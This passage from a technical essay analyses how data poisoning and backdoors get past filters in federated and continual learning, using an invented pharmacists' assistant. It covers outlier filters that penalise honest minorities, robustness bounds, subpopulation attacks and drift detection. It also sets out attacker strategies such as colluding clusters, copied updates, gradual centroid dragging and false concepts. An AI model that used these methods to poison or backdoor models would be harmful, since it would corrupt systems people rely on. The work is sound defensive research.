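One remedy is to compare each user with similar users instead of with everyone. If the filter in the two-group example used a separate mean and standard deviation for each group, it would reject 4.6% of each group. The minority's rejection rate would fall from 68%, while the overall rate would hardly change.

The filter would also become weaker against some attacks. If an attacker sent poisoned inputs whose numbers were distributed like the minority's, the original filter would reject 68% of them, while the new one would treat them as coming from the minority and reject 4.6%. Some of the old filter's apparent strength came from rejecting most inputs in that region, poisoned or not.

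Singh and colleagues tested three versions of this idea. In the first, microaggregation, clients who consider themselves part of a minority disclose attributes such as gender or ethnicity to other clients. An algorithm then sorts the clients into clusters of at least k similar members. The filter looks for outliers within each cluster, and the server combines the clusters in proportion to their size. The second version fits several overlapping normal distributions to the updates and rejects any update that is improbable under all of them combined. The third, DBSCAN, finds dense regions of any shape and rejects updates that belong to none. The second and third versions need no personal information.

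| Honest minority updates rejected | Standard filter | Microaggregation | Normal distributions | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 183 | 102 | 131 | 126 |
| Olympic athletes | 385 | 213 | 227 | 234 |
| Bank Marketing | 271 | 158 | 172 | 164 |

Microaggregation reduced these errors by 42% to 45%, and the other two methods reduced them by 28% to 41%. With clusters of at least three clients, microaggregation also raised accuracy for minority clients by 2 to 7 percentage points compared with the standard filter. Accuracy for majority clients also rose in these tests.

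The accuracy figures are probably too high. Adult Income has records of 4,228 Black people, but the 19 minority clients held 28,500 records in total, 1,500 each, so the average record must have appeared almost seven times. The other two datasets have the same problem. The model may have trained on some of the records used to test it. On Bank Marketing, a model trained on the pooled data classified 86% of divorced customers correctly, while the federated model with microaggregation reached 97%, and federated training would not normally beat pooled training by that much. Repeated records also make minority clients more alike than real ones would be, which helps any method that looks for clusters.

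A more basic difficulty is that very small groups may not form a usable cluster. In a cluster of n members, no one can be more than

(n − 1) / √n

standard deviations from the cluster's own mean, because an extreme member also shifts the mean and increases the standard deviation. For three members the limit is 1.15, and for five it is 1.79. A rule that rejects anyone beyond two standard deviations could therefore never reject a member of a cluster with fewer than six. Larger clusters make outliers visible again but may mix the minority with other people. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, microaggregation with at least five clients per cluster gave lower accuracy than with at least three, and they suggest that larger clusters lose information.

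Their DBSCAN results are consistent with this. When an update needed 5 neighbours to anchor a cluster, accuracy for the minority on Adult Income was between 96% and 98%. When it needed 28, accuracy was 92% to 93%. There were only 19 minority clients, too few to form a cluster that dense by themselves. But the researchers also changed the size of the neighbourhood, so the drop may have more than one cause.

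Clustering doesn't help a client that is the only one of its kind, like the sixth client in the OR experiment. The server could instead judge an update by its effect on the model. Rance and Svoboda tried a filter that rejects updates that make the model noticeably less fair across known groups. It almost completely stopped an attack meant to make a CIFAR-10 model work well on some classes and badly on others. But when they repeated the six-client experiment with XOR instead of OR, the model's accuracy on the unusual client's data fell to 75%, compared with 100% for the other five. An update that teaches the model something new may reduce accuracy or fairness for a few rounds before improving them, and this filter measures the effect only one round ahead.

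Attackers can also form their own clusters. If the minimum size is five, someone with five accounts can send five similar poisoned updates, which look normal when compared with one another. In microaggregation, the attacker could also claim attributes that would group the accounts together. Because the server weights clusters by size, five such accounts among 50 clients would get a tenth of the total weight, the same as with no filter. Singh and colleagues recommend a minimum size large enough to make collusion on that scale unlikely, but this excludes smaller honest groups. Each of their experiments had only one attacker, and they leave collusion to future work.

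Some defences treat similarity as evidence of an attack. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, describes one called FoolsGold, which is meant to stop a person who controls many fake clients. Those clients work towards the same goal, so their updates tend to resemble each other more than honest ones do. FoolsGold therefore gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar. Five clinics that share a dialect might lose influence under this rule because their updates are alike, which is also why DBSCAN would accept them. According to *FedNIA* (2025), FoolsGold tends to flag honest participants by mistake, which makes the trained model worse.

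The two approaches make opposite assumptions about who is likely to send similar updates, and either can be reasonable. A sudden group of near-identical clients is suspicious where accounts are free and anonymous, but among hospitals that have signed a contract it more likely reflects a shared speciality. An attacker who understands the rule can adapt to it. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) observe that when clients' data differs, defences often reject honest outliers and accept carefully designed malicious updates, since an attacker can choose where to place an update while an honest minority client has to send whatever its data produces.

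## Whether the data alone can separate novelty from attack

There is a short argument that, for some inputs, no filter can use the data alone to tell a clinic with an unusual dialect from an attacker who imitates it. The filters that rejected minority clients may have been crude, and a better one might learn to make this distinction for other inputs.

### The argument

1. The filter decides from an input's content and nothing else.
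2. An attacker can submit anything that an honest user could submit.
3. Some inputs that would serve an attacker are also ones that honest users submit.

If an honest source and an attacker send the same input, a filter that uses only the data has to treat both copies alike, as with the pharmacist's sentence and the saboteur's copy of it. Making the filter random doesn't help, because a filter that rejects such a sentence 30% of the time rejects it at that rate whoever sent it.

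The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must also reject a premise. But the conclusion covers only inputs that both honest and hostile senders would submit. Honest pharmacists almost never type the nonsense word that an attacker has chosen as a trigger, so a filter can reject inputs containing it and lose almost no honest data. The practical difficulty depends on how much honest and hostile data overlap, and on what the overlap contains.

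### How overlap limits every filter

Let P(x) be the probability that an honest user's message is x, and Q(x) the probability that an attacker's message is x. For any filter with detection rate d and false-positive rate f,

d − f ≤ TV(P, Q), where TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if honest and hostile messages follow the same distribution and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. The proof uses the fact that d is the total of Q over the messages the filter rejects and f is the total of P over the same messages, so d − f is the total of Q(x) − P(x) over them. This total is largest when the filter rejects exactly the messages that are more common among attackers than among honest senders, and it then equals TV.

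Here is an invented example for the pharmacists' assistant.

| Kind of message | Share of honest messages | Share of hostile messages |
|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 97% | 20% |
| Report of a changed dose limit | 2% | 50% |
| Text containing a nonsense word | 1% | 30% |

If the filter can distinguish only these three kinds, the distance is 0.48 + 0.29 = 0.77. The best filter by this measure rejects the last two kinds, which gives a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3%. An operator would probably be happy with those rates, even though the filter rejects every honest report of a changed dose limit. Those reports may be the only messages in the table that the model could have learned anything from.

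The bound also holds within each kind of message. If attackers word their false dose reports the way pharmacists word true ones, and the figures have the same distribution, the distance between true and false dose reports is zero, and any filter's detection rate on them equals its false-positive rate. So the distance over all messages can be large even when no filter can separate true from false among the novel ones.

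Testing a filter can give a lower bound on the distance, but it can't show that the distance is small, because a better filter might give a higher bound. On one of the Phantom Transfer datasets, the word-frequency filter's detection rate was 1.5 percentage points above its false-positive rate, so the distance there was at least 0.015.

Small differences also add up when a filter can judge many messages together. For n independent messages from one source, the distance can be as large as

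1 − (1 − TV)ⁿ

With a distance of 0.015 per message, this ceiling is 95% for 200 messages. At that level the bound no longer rules out a good detector, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The operator also has to know which 200 messages belong together, and their text may not reveal that.

### A hat and a tennis ball

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows how ordinary a backdoor can look. The researchers pasted generated images of hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and kept every label correct. A classifier trained on this data leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. They had planted the hats as a trigger, but an honest cat owner might well upload similar photos.

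ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and a classifier trained on the unaltered dataset can answer "tennis ball" when one is pasted into a picture of something else. Researchers have also found that deer antlers work the same way on CIFAR-10. Most definitions of a backdoor would include the tennis ball, although nobody planted it. A filter that removed the photos responsible would also remove what the model needs to recognise tennis balls.

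Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about natural data or the attack. The two examples support this by showing that such triggers exist, but they don't measure how well any detector performs against them. The pasted hats were also only somewhat realistic, so a careful reviewer might have noticed them.

Every existing defence must then rest on some assumption, whether or not its designers stated it. Khaddaj and colleagues found four kinds.

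| What the defence assumes | How the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones in the model's internal representations. | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that does not lie apart. |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch. | An attacker can choose something else that is hard to notice, such as a hat. |
| Training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. | An attacker can build poison from correctly labelled examples, which may well improve it. |
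| The features a model needs each occur in more examples than the attacker can submit. | Many useful features are rare. |

The last assumption is the most attractive because it can yield a proof that no attack below a given size will succeed, but it is also the worst suited to continual learning. One way to get such a proof is to train separate models on separate parts of the data and let them vote, so that each poisoned input can influence only one vote. If there are 100 models and five pharmacists have each sent one message about a new drug, at most five models have learned about it, and the other 95 outvote them, just as they would if the five messages were poisoned.

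### When the strongest feature is the useful one

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is anything an example either has or lacks, such as a hat or the name of a drug. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature, after training on data that contains k other examples with it. They use an output that is higher when the model favours the label in the data more clearly. The strength of the feature is

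s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. They defend the assumption with a neat argument. A successful backdoor must take the model from ignoring the trigger to obeying it, so its strength must be high somewhere along the way. If some natural feature were stronger still, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

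There is reason to regard strong features as dangerous, but they can still be useful. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, which is a strong feature because one more photo quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. Grass and sky are weak features because the model gains little from another photo of them. The name of a drug introduced last week would also be a strong feature. Suppose that ten messages about the drug raise the model's accuracy on questions about it from 5% to 85%, while ten more routine questions raise accuracy on routine questions from 90% to 91%. A defence that discards the examples with the strongest feature would discard the messages about the drug.

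Their method worked well against the attacks they tried. For each experiment, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, estimated how much each image affected the output on every other image, and looked for a group of images that strongly supported one another. They then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores, or 20% in one case. Across eight attacks, the undefended models classified between 11% and 76% of images correctly when the trigger was present. After filtering, accuracy with the trigger was 83% to 85%, close to the accuracy without it.

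Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When 1.5% of the images were poisoned, at least 85% of the images the filter removed must have been clean. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so a model can do without many of them. A stream in which only five messages mention a new drug doesn't have enough examples to spare. Like other filters with a quota, this one would discard honest data even without an attack.

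In one of the eight experiments, with 5% of the images poisoned, the attack was so thorough that adding or removing a few poisoned images changed nothing, and the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. The trigger stood out only when the researchers estimated strength on subsets with 30% of the data instead of 50%. In continual learning, a large number of identical poisoned inputs could therefore look weak while the first few reports of a new drug look strong.

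### A proof with one weight

The total variation bound describes what a filter could achieve if its designer knew both distributions, but an operator knows neither, because this week's honest users may differ from last week's and no one has labelled the attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this uncertainty imposes a lower bound on error in federated learning, using a model with a single weight, x.

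Suppose that 95 of 100 clients have the loss x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The other five, the odd clients, have the loss x²/2 − 10x, which is lowest at x = 10. In general, a share δ of the clients has the loss μx²/2 − ax, and the rest have μx²/2. Here μ sets how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum, and for a given μ, a sets how far the odd clients' minimum is from 0.

In the first world, all the clients are honest, and the five odd ones have unusual patients. The server should minimise the average loss of all 100, which is

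μx²/2 − δax

and has its minimum at x = δa/μ, or 0.5 in the example. In the second world, the five odd clients are attackers who send exactly the updates that honest clients with unusual patients would send. The server should now minimise the average loss of the other 95, and the right answer is x = 0.

The server receives the same updates in both worlds, so it ends up with the same x. Its error, meaning how far the loss lies above the lowest possible value, is

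(μ/2) · (x − δa/μ)² in the first world and (μ/2) · x² in the second.

The next table gives the result for three possible rules.

| Rule | Final x | Error if the odd clients are honest | Error if they are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the average of all updates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Follow the median | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Moving x away from 0.25 increases the error in one of the two worlds, so no rule can guarantee an error below 0.031. Choosing x at random doesn't help, because the average of the two errors is at least 0.031 for every x. More rounds of training don't help either, because they only produce more of the same updates.

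To state the bound in terms of heterogeneity, note that the honest clients' gradients in the first world differ from their average by ζ² = δ(1 − δ)a², which is 4.75 in the example. Substituting this into the error at the halfway point gives

error ≥ δ²a²/(8μ) = δζ² / (8μ(1 − δ))

which is of the order δζ²/μ. (The published proof has 1/4 where this calculation has 1/8, because a factor of one half drops out of its last step. The order is the same.) The unavoidable error therefore grows in proportion to the share of clients who might be hostile and to the squared differences among honest ones. If honest clients all had the same data, it would vanish.

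The error of 0.125 from ignoring the five odd clients is an average across all clients. If those five are honest and the server settles on 0 instead of 0.5, the error rises by 4.9 for each of them and falls by 0.125 for each of the other 95.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) sharpened the result in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*. They split the error of robust training into a part that shrinks with more computation and a permanent part that comes from hostile clients together with differences among honest ones. They proved lower bounds on both parts, including for the non-convex losses typical of neural networks, and designed methods that nearly reach those bounds.

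### The same bound limits the damage

The bound is less bad for the defender than it sounds, because an attacker who wants to stay indistinguishable from an unusual honest client can influence the model only as much as such a client might.

A much stronger pull would distort a plain average, but a robust rule can suppress it because no honest client is nearly as unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a suitable rule keeps the lasting error to at most the order of δζ², which matches the impossibility result up to constant factors.

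Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a lower bound on the error by comparing two scenarios that both contain attackers. If 5% of clients are hostile and honest ones differ by 4.75, no method can guarantee an error below 0.033. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, showed that gradient descent with a good robust rule matches this bound up to a constant factor. For one rule they analyse, the factor is 24, so the guaranteed error in the example is at most 0.79. The gap between 0.033 and 0.79 is wide, but it is finite and doesn't depend on how inventive the attackers are.

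The guarantee concerns average loss over honest clients, so a rule can satisfy it even if it ignores the unusual ones and the model learns nothing from their data.

These lower bounds also describe worst cases. They prove that some problems are this hard, but a particular operator's problem may be easier. Allouah and colleagues, for example, trained a simple regression model with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three attackers. Robust training succeeded, although the older theory did not guarantee it for a problem of this kind.

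### Whether larger models escape

In the one-weight example, no single value of x suits everybody, but a larger model might make the compromise unnecessary. If the five clinics write in a recognisable dialect, a model with a second weight that acts only on that dialect could give them the answer they need without changing the answer for everyone else.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that robust training can reach the true optimum under a condition of this kind. For every setting x of the weights, the honest clients' losses L_j and their average L must satisfy

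average of ‖∇L_j(x) − ∇L(x)‖² ≤ B² · ‖∇L(x)‖², with B² < 1/(60cδ)

where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. The differences between honest clients must shrink as training approaches the optimum, and at the optimum every honest client's gradient must be zero. One set of weights then suits all of them at once, which is plausible if the model has far more weights than it needs to fit the data. Honest updates fade away towards the end of training, and an attacker who keeps pushing stands out. When the researchers widened their network for handwritten digits, the measured B² fell.

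The condition is strict, requiring B² to be below one third when c = 1 and 5% of clients are hostile. In the one-weight example, no value of B² would work, because at x = 0.5 the average gradient is zero while each odd client's gradient is −9.5.

A larger model doesn't help when the same input has two right answers. If a drug's maximum dose is three grams in one country and four in another, and the question doesn't mention the country, no model can give a single dose that is correct in both.

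Continual learning can make the condition harder to meet even when all honest clients will eventually agree. For example, a model may have already fitted its honest clients, so that their gradients are near zero, when a regulator changes a dose limit and a share p of those clients hears of it first. If the clients who have heard all send the same large update and the others send almost nothing, the variance across honest clients is 1/p − 1 times the squared average gradient, so B² must be at least 1/p − 1.

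Allouah and colleagues proved that if the hostile share of clients reaches 1/(2 + B²), no method can guarantee any limit on the error for all problems with that value of B².

| Honest clients who have the news | Smallest possible B² | Hostile share at which guarantees fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 10% | 9 | 9.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0% |

The guarantee in each row fails once there are as many attackers as honest clients who have the new information. If three clinics report a new limit, and three or more clients might be lying, the clinics' reports alone can't establish that the limit has changed. A larger model can store both the old limit and the new one, but its size doesn't help determine which is correct.

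### Harm without unusual data

Poison has to differ from honest data somewhere to do harm, so a filter could measure an input's effect on the model rather than its appearance. But the difference may lie in the proportions of the data, or in how the model treats one small group.

Attackers can do harm just by changing the proportions of honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues tested attackers who pick one honest client and copy its updates exactly. They trained models on handwritten digits, with 5 attackers among 25 clients, and measured the following accuracies.

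| Rule | Similar clients | Differing clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |

Each attacker's update was a copy of an honest one, so no test of a single update could have identified the attackers. The copies made one client seem more typical than it was, and the robust rules then gave too little weight to others. Plain averaging, which excludes no one, lost almost no performance.

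In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied attacks meant to make a model fail on a chosen subpopulation, such as people of a certain age and ethnicity, while working normally for everyone else. In the simplest version, the attacker gives ordinary examples of that group a wrong label. In a training set of 7,000 face photos, about 29 such examples raised a gender classifier's error rate on one group by 50 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the five worst-affected groups fell by an average of 62 points, while accuracy on all other images fell by only about 1.3.

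An operator who checks overall accuracy would see a small drop, which an update on clean data can also cause. The damage can easily fall on people the model already has few examples of. In census records, a stronger version of the attack reduced accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women who had finished high school.

Jagielski and colleagues then ran existing filters on the poisoned data. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model and drops the examples with the highest loss. They gave it the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real operator wouldn't know. TRIM removed nearly all the damage for some groups of faces, cutting it from 48 points to nothing in one case, but for another group the damage rose from 24 points to 26.

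A constructed example shows how such a filter can make things worse. An attacker added 30 mislabelled points to one of three groups of 20 points. The poison outnumbered the group's honest points, so the model learned the wrong label there. The honest points then had the higher loss, so TRIM discarded them as poison. In the same way, 30 false reports of a dose limit could lead the filter to discard 20 true ones.

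Filters designed to find backdoors did no better. Activation clustering groups examples by the model's internal activity, and the spectral signatures method uses the same kind of data to give each example an outlier score. In the table, "damage" means the increase in the error rate on the attacked group.

| Data and filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before filtering | Damage after filtering |
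|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 points | 18.8 points |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 points | 29.0 points |
| Film reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 points | 47.7 points |
| Film reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 points | 51.7 points |

In the first row, the filter caught every poisoned photo, but the group was hardly better off because the filter also removed a quarter of the training data. In the last row, the filter removed a smaller share of the poison than of the data as a whole, so removing data at random would have worked slightly better.

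Jagielski and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for models that decide separately for each group. If n training examples come from k groups, an attacker needs at most n/k examples to make every such model differ from the unpoisoned one more often than not. With 10,000 examples and 100 groups, the attacker needs at most 100. Intuitively, the smallest group has no more than n/k members, and the attacker can add an equal number of examples with the opposite label. The model then has two equally large sets that contradict each other, and nothing in the data shows which is the original.

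The paper acknowledges limits to this result. Real models don't treat groups entirely separately, and accuracy on the targeted group never fell to zero, even when there were twice as many poisoned examples as examples from the group. The theorem also applies only to defences without human input. The paper suggests that a varied and carefully labelled validation set could expose an attack, if the operator knows which groups to include.

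Somebody could have identified the wrong labels in these experiments by checking them. A person would often notice a mislabelled face, and a filter that is already accurate on the subject might too. Such filters work best where the model has least to learn. When a dose limit has just changed, neither the filter nor the model has the new value to check an input against.

### What blending in costs the attacker

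Detection is hard where honest and hostile data overlap, but an attacker has to give something up to stay there. Suppose that no single input can produce a gradient longer than R, and that poison makes up a share π of a batch. Compared with a fully honest batch, the average gradient then moves by at most

2πR · TV(P, Q)

If 1% of the batch is poison and R is 1, an attack with a distance of 0.1 can move the average by at most 0.002, compared with 0.02 for one not designed to blend in.

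In the example with three kinds of message, 2% of honest messages reported a changed dose limit. An attacker who wants to stay within a distance of 0.1 can devote at most 12% of messages to such reports, so planting 250 false ones takes about 2,080 messages, most of them harmless. The attacker needs the harmless messages only if the defender checks proportions. A filter that judges messages one at a time and accepts dose reports will accept all 250 false reports without them.

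Some published backdoors come with proofs that they are undetectable, but those proofs concern a different attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that a firm that controls the training of a client's model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In some cases this holds even for a test with full access to the weights and training data. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger result for a large class of networks. They make the total variation distance between backdoored models and honestly trained ones so small that even unlimited computing power would barely help someone inspecting the weights.

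A user who can only send messages has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing detectors can pick up statistical traces of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also notes that poisoning attacks have no formal guarantee of secrecy and can leave separable signatures in what the model learns. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), poisoning is limited to what the type of model can learn. An attacker who works through data therefore has to supply a learnable pattern, and a defender with the same data has some chance of learning it too.

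That chance is better for a backdoor, which needs a repeated link between a trigger and a response, than for a false dose limit stated in plain words, whose only pattern is that several people have reported the same figure. It also depends on the poison being concentrated in one place. The limit of 2πR · TV applies to each batch separately, so it doesn't prevent an attacker from pushing the model slightly in the same direction in every batch for months.

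## Sudden honest change and slow attacks

Honest change is often more abrupt than an attack, which complicates telling the two apart by timing. A regulator may change a dose limit overnight, while an attacker may push a model slightly in every batch for months. These changes leave different histories, which an operator might hope to use even where no single input or batch reveals an attack.

### Three courses of change

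Research on data streams calls distribution shift over time concept drift. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe three courses it can take:

- Sudden drift: the new distribution replaces the old one from one input to the next. A regulator lowers a dose limit, and from that day every correct report gives the new figure.
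- Gradual drift: old and new kinds of input arrive side by side for a while, and the share of new ones grows. Clinics switch to a new drug one at a time.
- Incremental drift: the data passes through intermediate stages. Doctors grow more cautious, and the typical dose creeps down from four grams to three.

For gradual drift between times t₁ and t₂, the chance that input j comes from the new distribution is

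α = (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Their formula for incremental drift mixes the two distributions in the same proportions as the one for gradual drift, so any single input has the same probabilities under both, and only the verbal descriptions differ.

Attackers can follow any of these patterns. A crowd can post a false dose limit in one afternoon, a few accounts can post it slightly more often each week, and a patient attacker can raise the figure by a tenth of a gram at a time.

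### Limits on speed

The obvious way to use timing is to cap how much a model may change in a given period. Suppose an operator lets the pharmacists' assistant change its answer for one drug's maximum dose by at most 0.05 grams a week. When a regulator cuts the limit from four grams to three, the assistant needs 20 weeks to catch up, and it recommends too much until then. An attacker who wants to push the answer back up to four grams also needs 20 weeks, but can probably wait that long. In an epidemic the delay would do even more harm. Korycki and Krawczyk give the example of COVID-19, when models needed daily updates and any newly confirmed data was extremely valuable.

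The cap stops a crowd from changing the model overnight and gives the operator time to look for other evidence, but an attacker who discovers the cap can stay just below it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes attackers who probe a deployed classifier, then change their data to degrade the classifier and avoid its drift detector. The paper mainly covers inputs that get past a finished classifier, not poisoned training data. A training filter is harder to probe because senders can't see which messages it rejects, though a model that updates every few hours would reveal something through its answers.

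### A filter with a moving centre

Patience doesn't always help an attacker. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can drag a filter that keeps updating its own reference point. The filter has a centre c, based on the inputs it has accepted, and rejects anything further than a radius r from it. After accepting an input x, it moves the centre:

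c_new = c + (x − c) / n

where n sets how much history counts. The attacker wants the filter to accept some forbidden input outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov proved that the best strategy is to submit inputs at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the forbidden one. Each of them moves the centre by r/n. If nobody else sends anything and n is 1,000, the attacker can move the centre by three radii with 3,000 inputs.

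The attacker's speed limit also applies to honest change. If the honest average moves steadily by v per input, the centre trails it by about nv. Once that gap exceeds r, the filter rejects a typical honest input. The filter can therefore follow honest change only up to about r/n per input. If honest data jumps so far that all of it lands outside the radius, the centre never moves towards it, however many honest users report the same thing.

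A filter that never forgets is much harder for an attacker to shift. If it starts with n inputs, i attacking inputs can move its centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so with n = 1,000, moving it three radii takes about 19,000 inputs instead of 3,000. But the filter also adapts slowly to honest change. After 100,000 inputs, it needs another 100,000 from the new honest distribution to move its centre halfway to that distribution's centre.

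Now suppose that attackers supply a share ν of the accepted inputs, while honest inputs stay centred on the original point. When the centre is a distance D away from that point, each attacking input pushes it r/n further and each honest input pulls it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when

ν · r = (1 − ν) · D, so D = νr / (1 − ν)

With ν at 5%, the centre settles only 0.053r away. The value of n affects how quickly it gets there but not where it stops. With n at 1,000, the centre covers half that distance within about 730 inputs, and the attacker gains almost nothing from months of further effort.

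Whether a displacement of 0.053r is harmless depends on how far outside the radius the forbidden input lies. In a test on recorded web traffic, Kloft and Laskov let the attacker control all new inputs to a variant of this filter that started with 250 honest requests. The attacker had to replace at most 35% of those requests to get an exploit accepted. At the speed they observed, that is a displacement of less than 0.2r. By the formula, an attacker in a mixed stream would need to supply roughly 15% of the accepted traffic to get the hardest exploit accepted, and less for the others.

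The formula also assumes that the filter keeps accepting every honest input, but as the centre moves, honest inputs on the far side fall outside the radius and stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that restores a safe earlier state and pauses learning if the false-positive rate exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1% and ν at 5%, the centre can still move only 0.063r on average. But a new law would also make the filter reject many honest inputs, so the rule would restore the outdated state.

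### When honest data is scarce

The ratio ν/(1 − ν) is the number of attacking inputs divided by the number of honest ones. Suppose the filter keeps a separate centre for each subject, much as the filters described earlier compared users with their own group. Suppose also that an attacker sends ten false messages a week about one subject.

| Honest messages a week on that subject | Attacker's share | Where the centre settles |
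|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.001r |
| 190 | 5% | 0.053r |
| 10 | 50% | r |
| 5 | 67% | 2r |

The last two rows understate the problem. By the time the centre has moved that far, the filter rejects many or all of the honest messages and does little or nothing to stop the attacker. A drug in its first week on the market belongs in those rows. Ten false messages would barely move a single centre for all subjects, but a filter using that centre might also reject most honest messages about the drug.

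### Small leaks over many rounds

A backdoor is the extreme case, because honest clients have almost no data that contains the trigger. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) gives the example of a stop sign with a small white square on it, which an attacker labels as a yield sign. Honest updates therefore do little to correct the malicious ones that get past the filter. If ten malicious clients take part in each round and a filter catches 99% of their updates, 1,200 still get through in 12,000 rounds.

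Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage. They trained a classifier of handwritten characters for 12,000 rounds with 3% of clients malicious. Under every existing defence they tried, the trigger eventually worked almost every time.

Shadow learning defends against backdoors with two models. The backbone model learns from every client, so it keeps up with honest change but also learns the backdoor. The system uses the backbone's answer unless it is the attacker's target label, in which case the shadow model decides. The shadow model learns only from clients that pass a filter, and the system stops its training early, before it has learned the backdoor. When the backbone's accuracy on the target label changes noticeably, the system trains a new shadow model from scratch.

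Early stopping works only if poison is rare. With 3% malicious clients, the classifier reached 99% accuracy while the trigger worked at most 1% of the time, but with 25%, the classifier learned the backdoor faster than the main task. The filter is meant to reduce the malicious share enough for early stopping to work. With the filter added, the trigger worked on 0.7% of the handwritten characters when 15% of clients were malicious, and on 5% when 45% were. Under the other defences, it worked at least 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 photos, the trigger worked 1.4% and 19% of the time under shadow learning at the same two malicious shares.

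To imitate honest change, Wang and colleagues cut the number of examples of four labels to a tenth partway through training. When 15% of clients were malicious, shadow learning kept 99.7% accuracy and the trigger worked 1% of the time. The shadow model alone was much less accurate because it had seen too few examples of the rarer labels. Combining the two models confines most of the filter's mistakes to one label. However, the honest change in this test affected labels other than the suspect one, so the filter didn't have to separate new honest examples of the suspect label from poisoned ones.

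When clients' data differed, the result depended on how much they revealed to the server.

| What each client sends for filtering | Trigger works, 15% malicious clients | Trigger works, 45% malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of each example with the suspect label | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| The average over its examples with that label | 3.1% | 11% |
| The average over all its examples | 57% | 74% |

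The first option protects privacy least. All three rely on a classifier with a limited list of labels. A language model that learns false dose limits has no such list, so an operator couldn't apply the method to it directly.

### False concepts

Attacks can also be fast. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish isolated poisoned points, such as single items with a wrong label, from a coherent false concept, whose poisoned items agree with one another and form a cluster, as items from a real new concept would. An outlier filter may catch some of the isolated points but has little chance of catching a false concept.

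False concepts are especially dangerous for systems with a drift detector, which signals when a model needs to learn something new. Ordinary drift detectors track a classifier's errors or compare recent data with older data, and react when the change passes a threshold. At a first warning, the system starts saving recent inputs. If the change continues, it replaces the classifier with a new one trained on those inputs. A false concept can therefore trigger the replacement and supply the new classifier's training data. The detector measures only the size of the change, so a false concept produces the same signal as a true one that differs equally from the old data. An attack during a real change can also slow or cancel the model's adaptation to that change.

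Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns from the data to compress each input together with its label and then reconstruct both. The detector averages the reconstruction error over batches of 25 to 100 inputs and fits a trend to the averages. It signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the later one. To protect it from poison, Korycki and Krawczyk reduce the effect of extreme examples on the network's weights and switch off input features that look like noise.

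Korycki and Krawczyk tested the new detector on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million items. For isolated poison, they gave 5% to 25% of the items random wrong labels. For false concepts, they inserted between 10 and 100 clusters of 250 artificial items each. Each detector triggered updates to the same type of classifier. The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks, and its classifier's accuracy never dropped sharply, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. With any of the five ordinary detectors, enough false concepts made the classifier worse than random guessing. The sizes of these differences are harder to interpret, because the robustness score is defined as the share of accuracy lost, so lower should be better, but the paper's tables treat higher scores as better.

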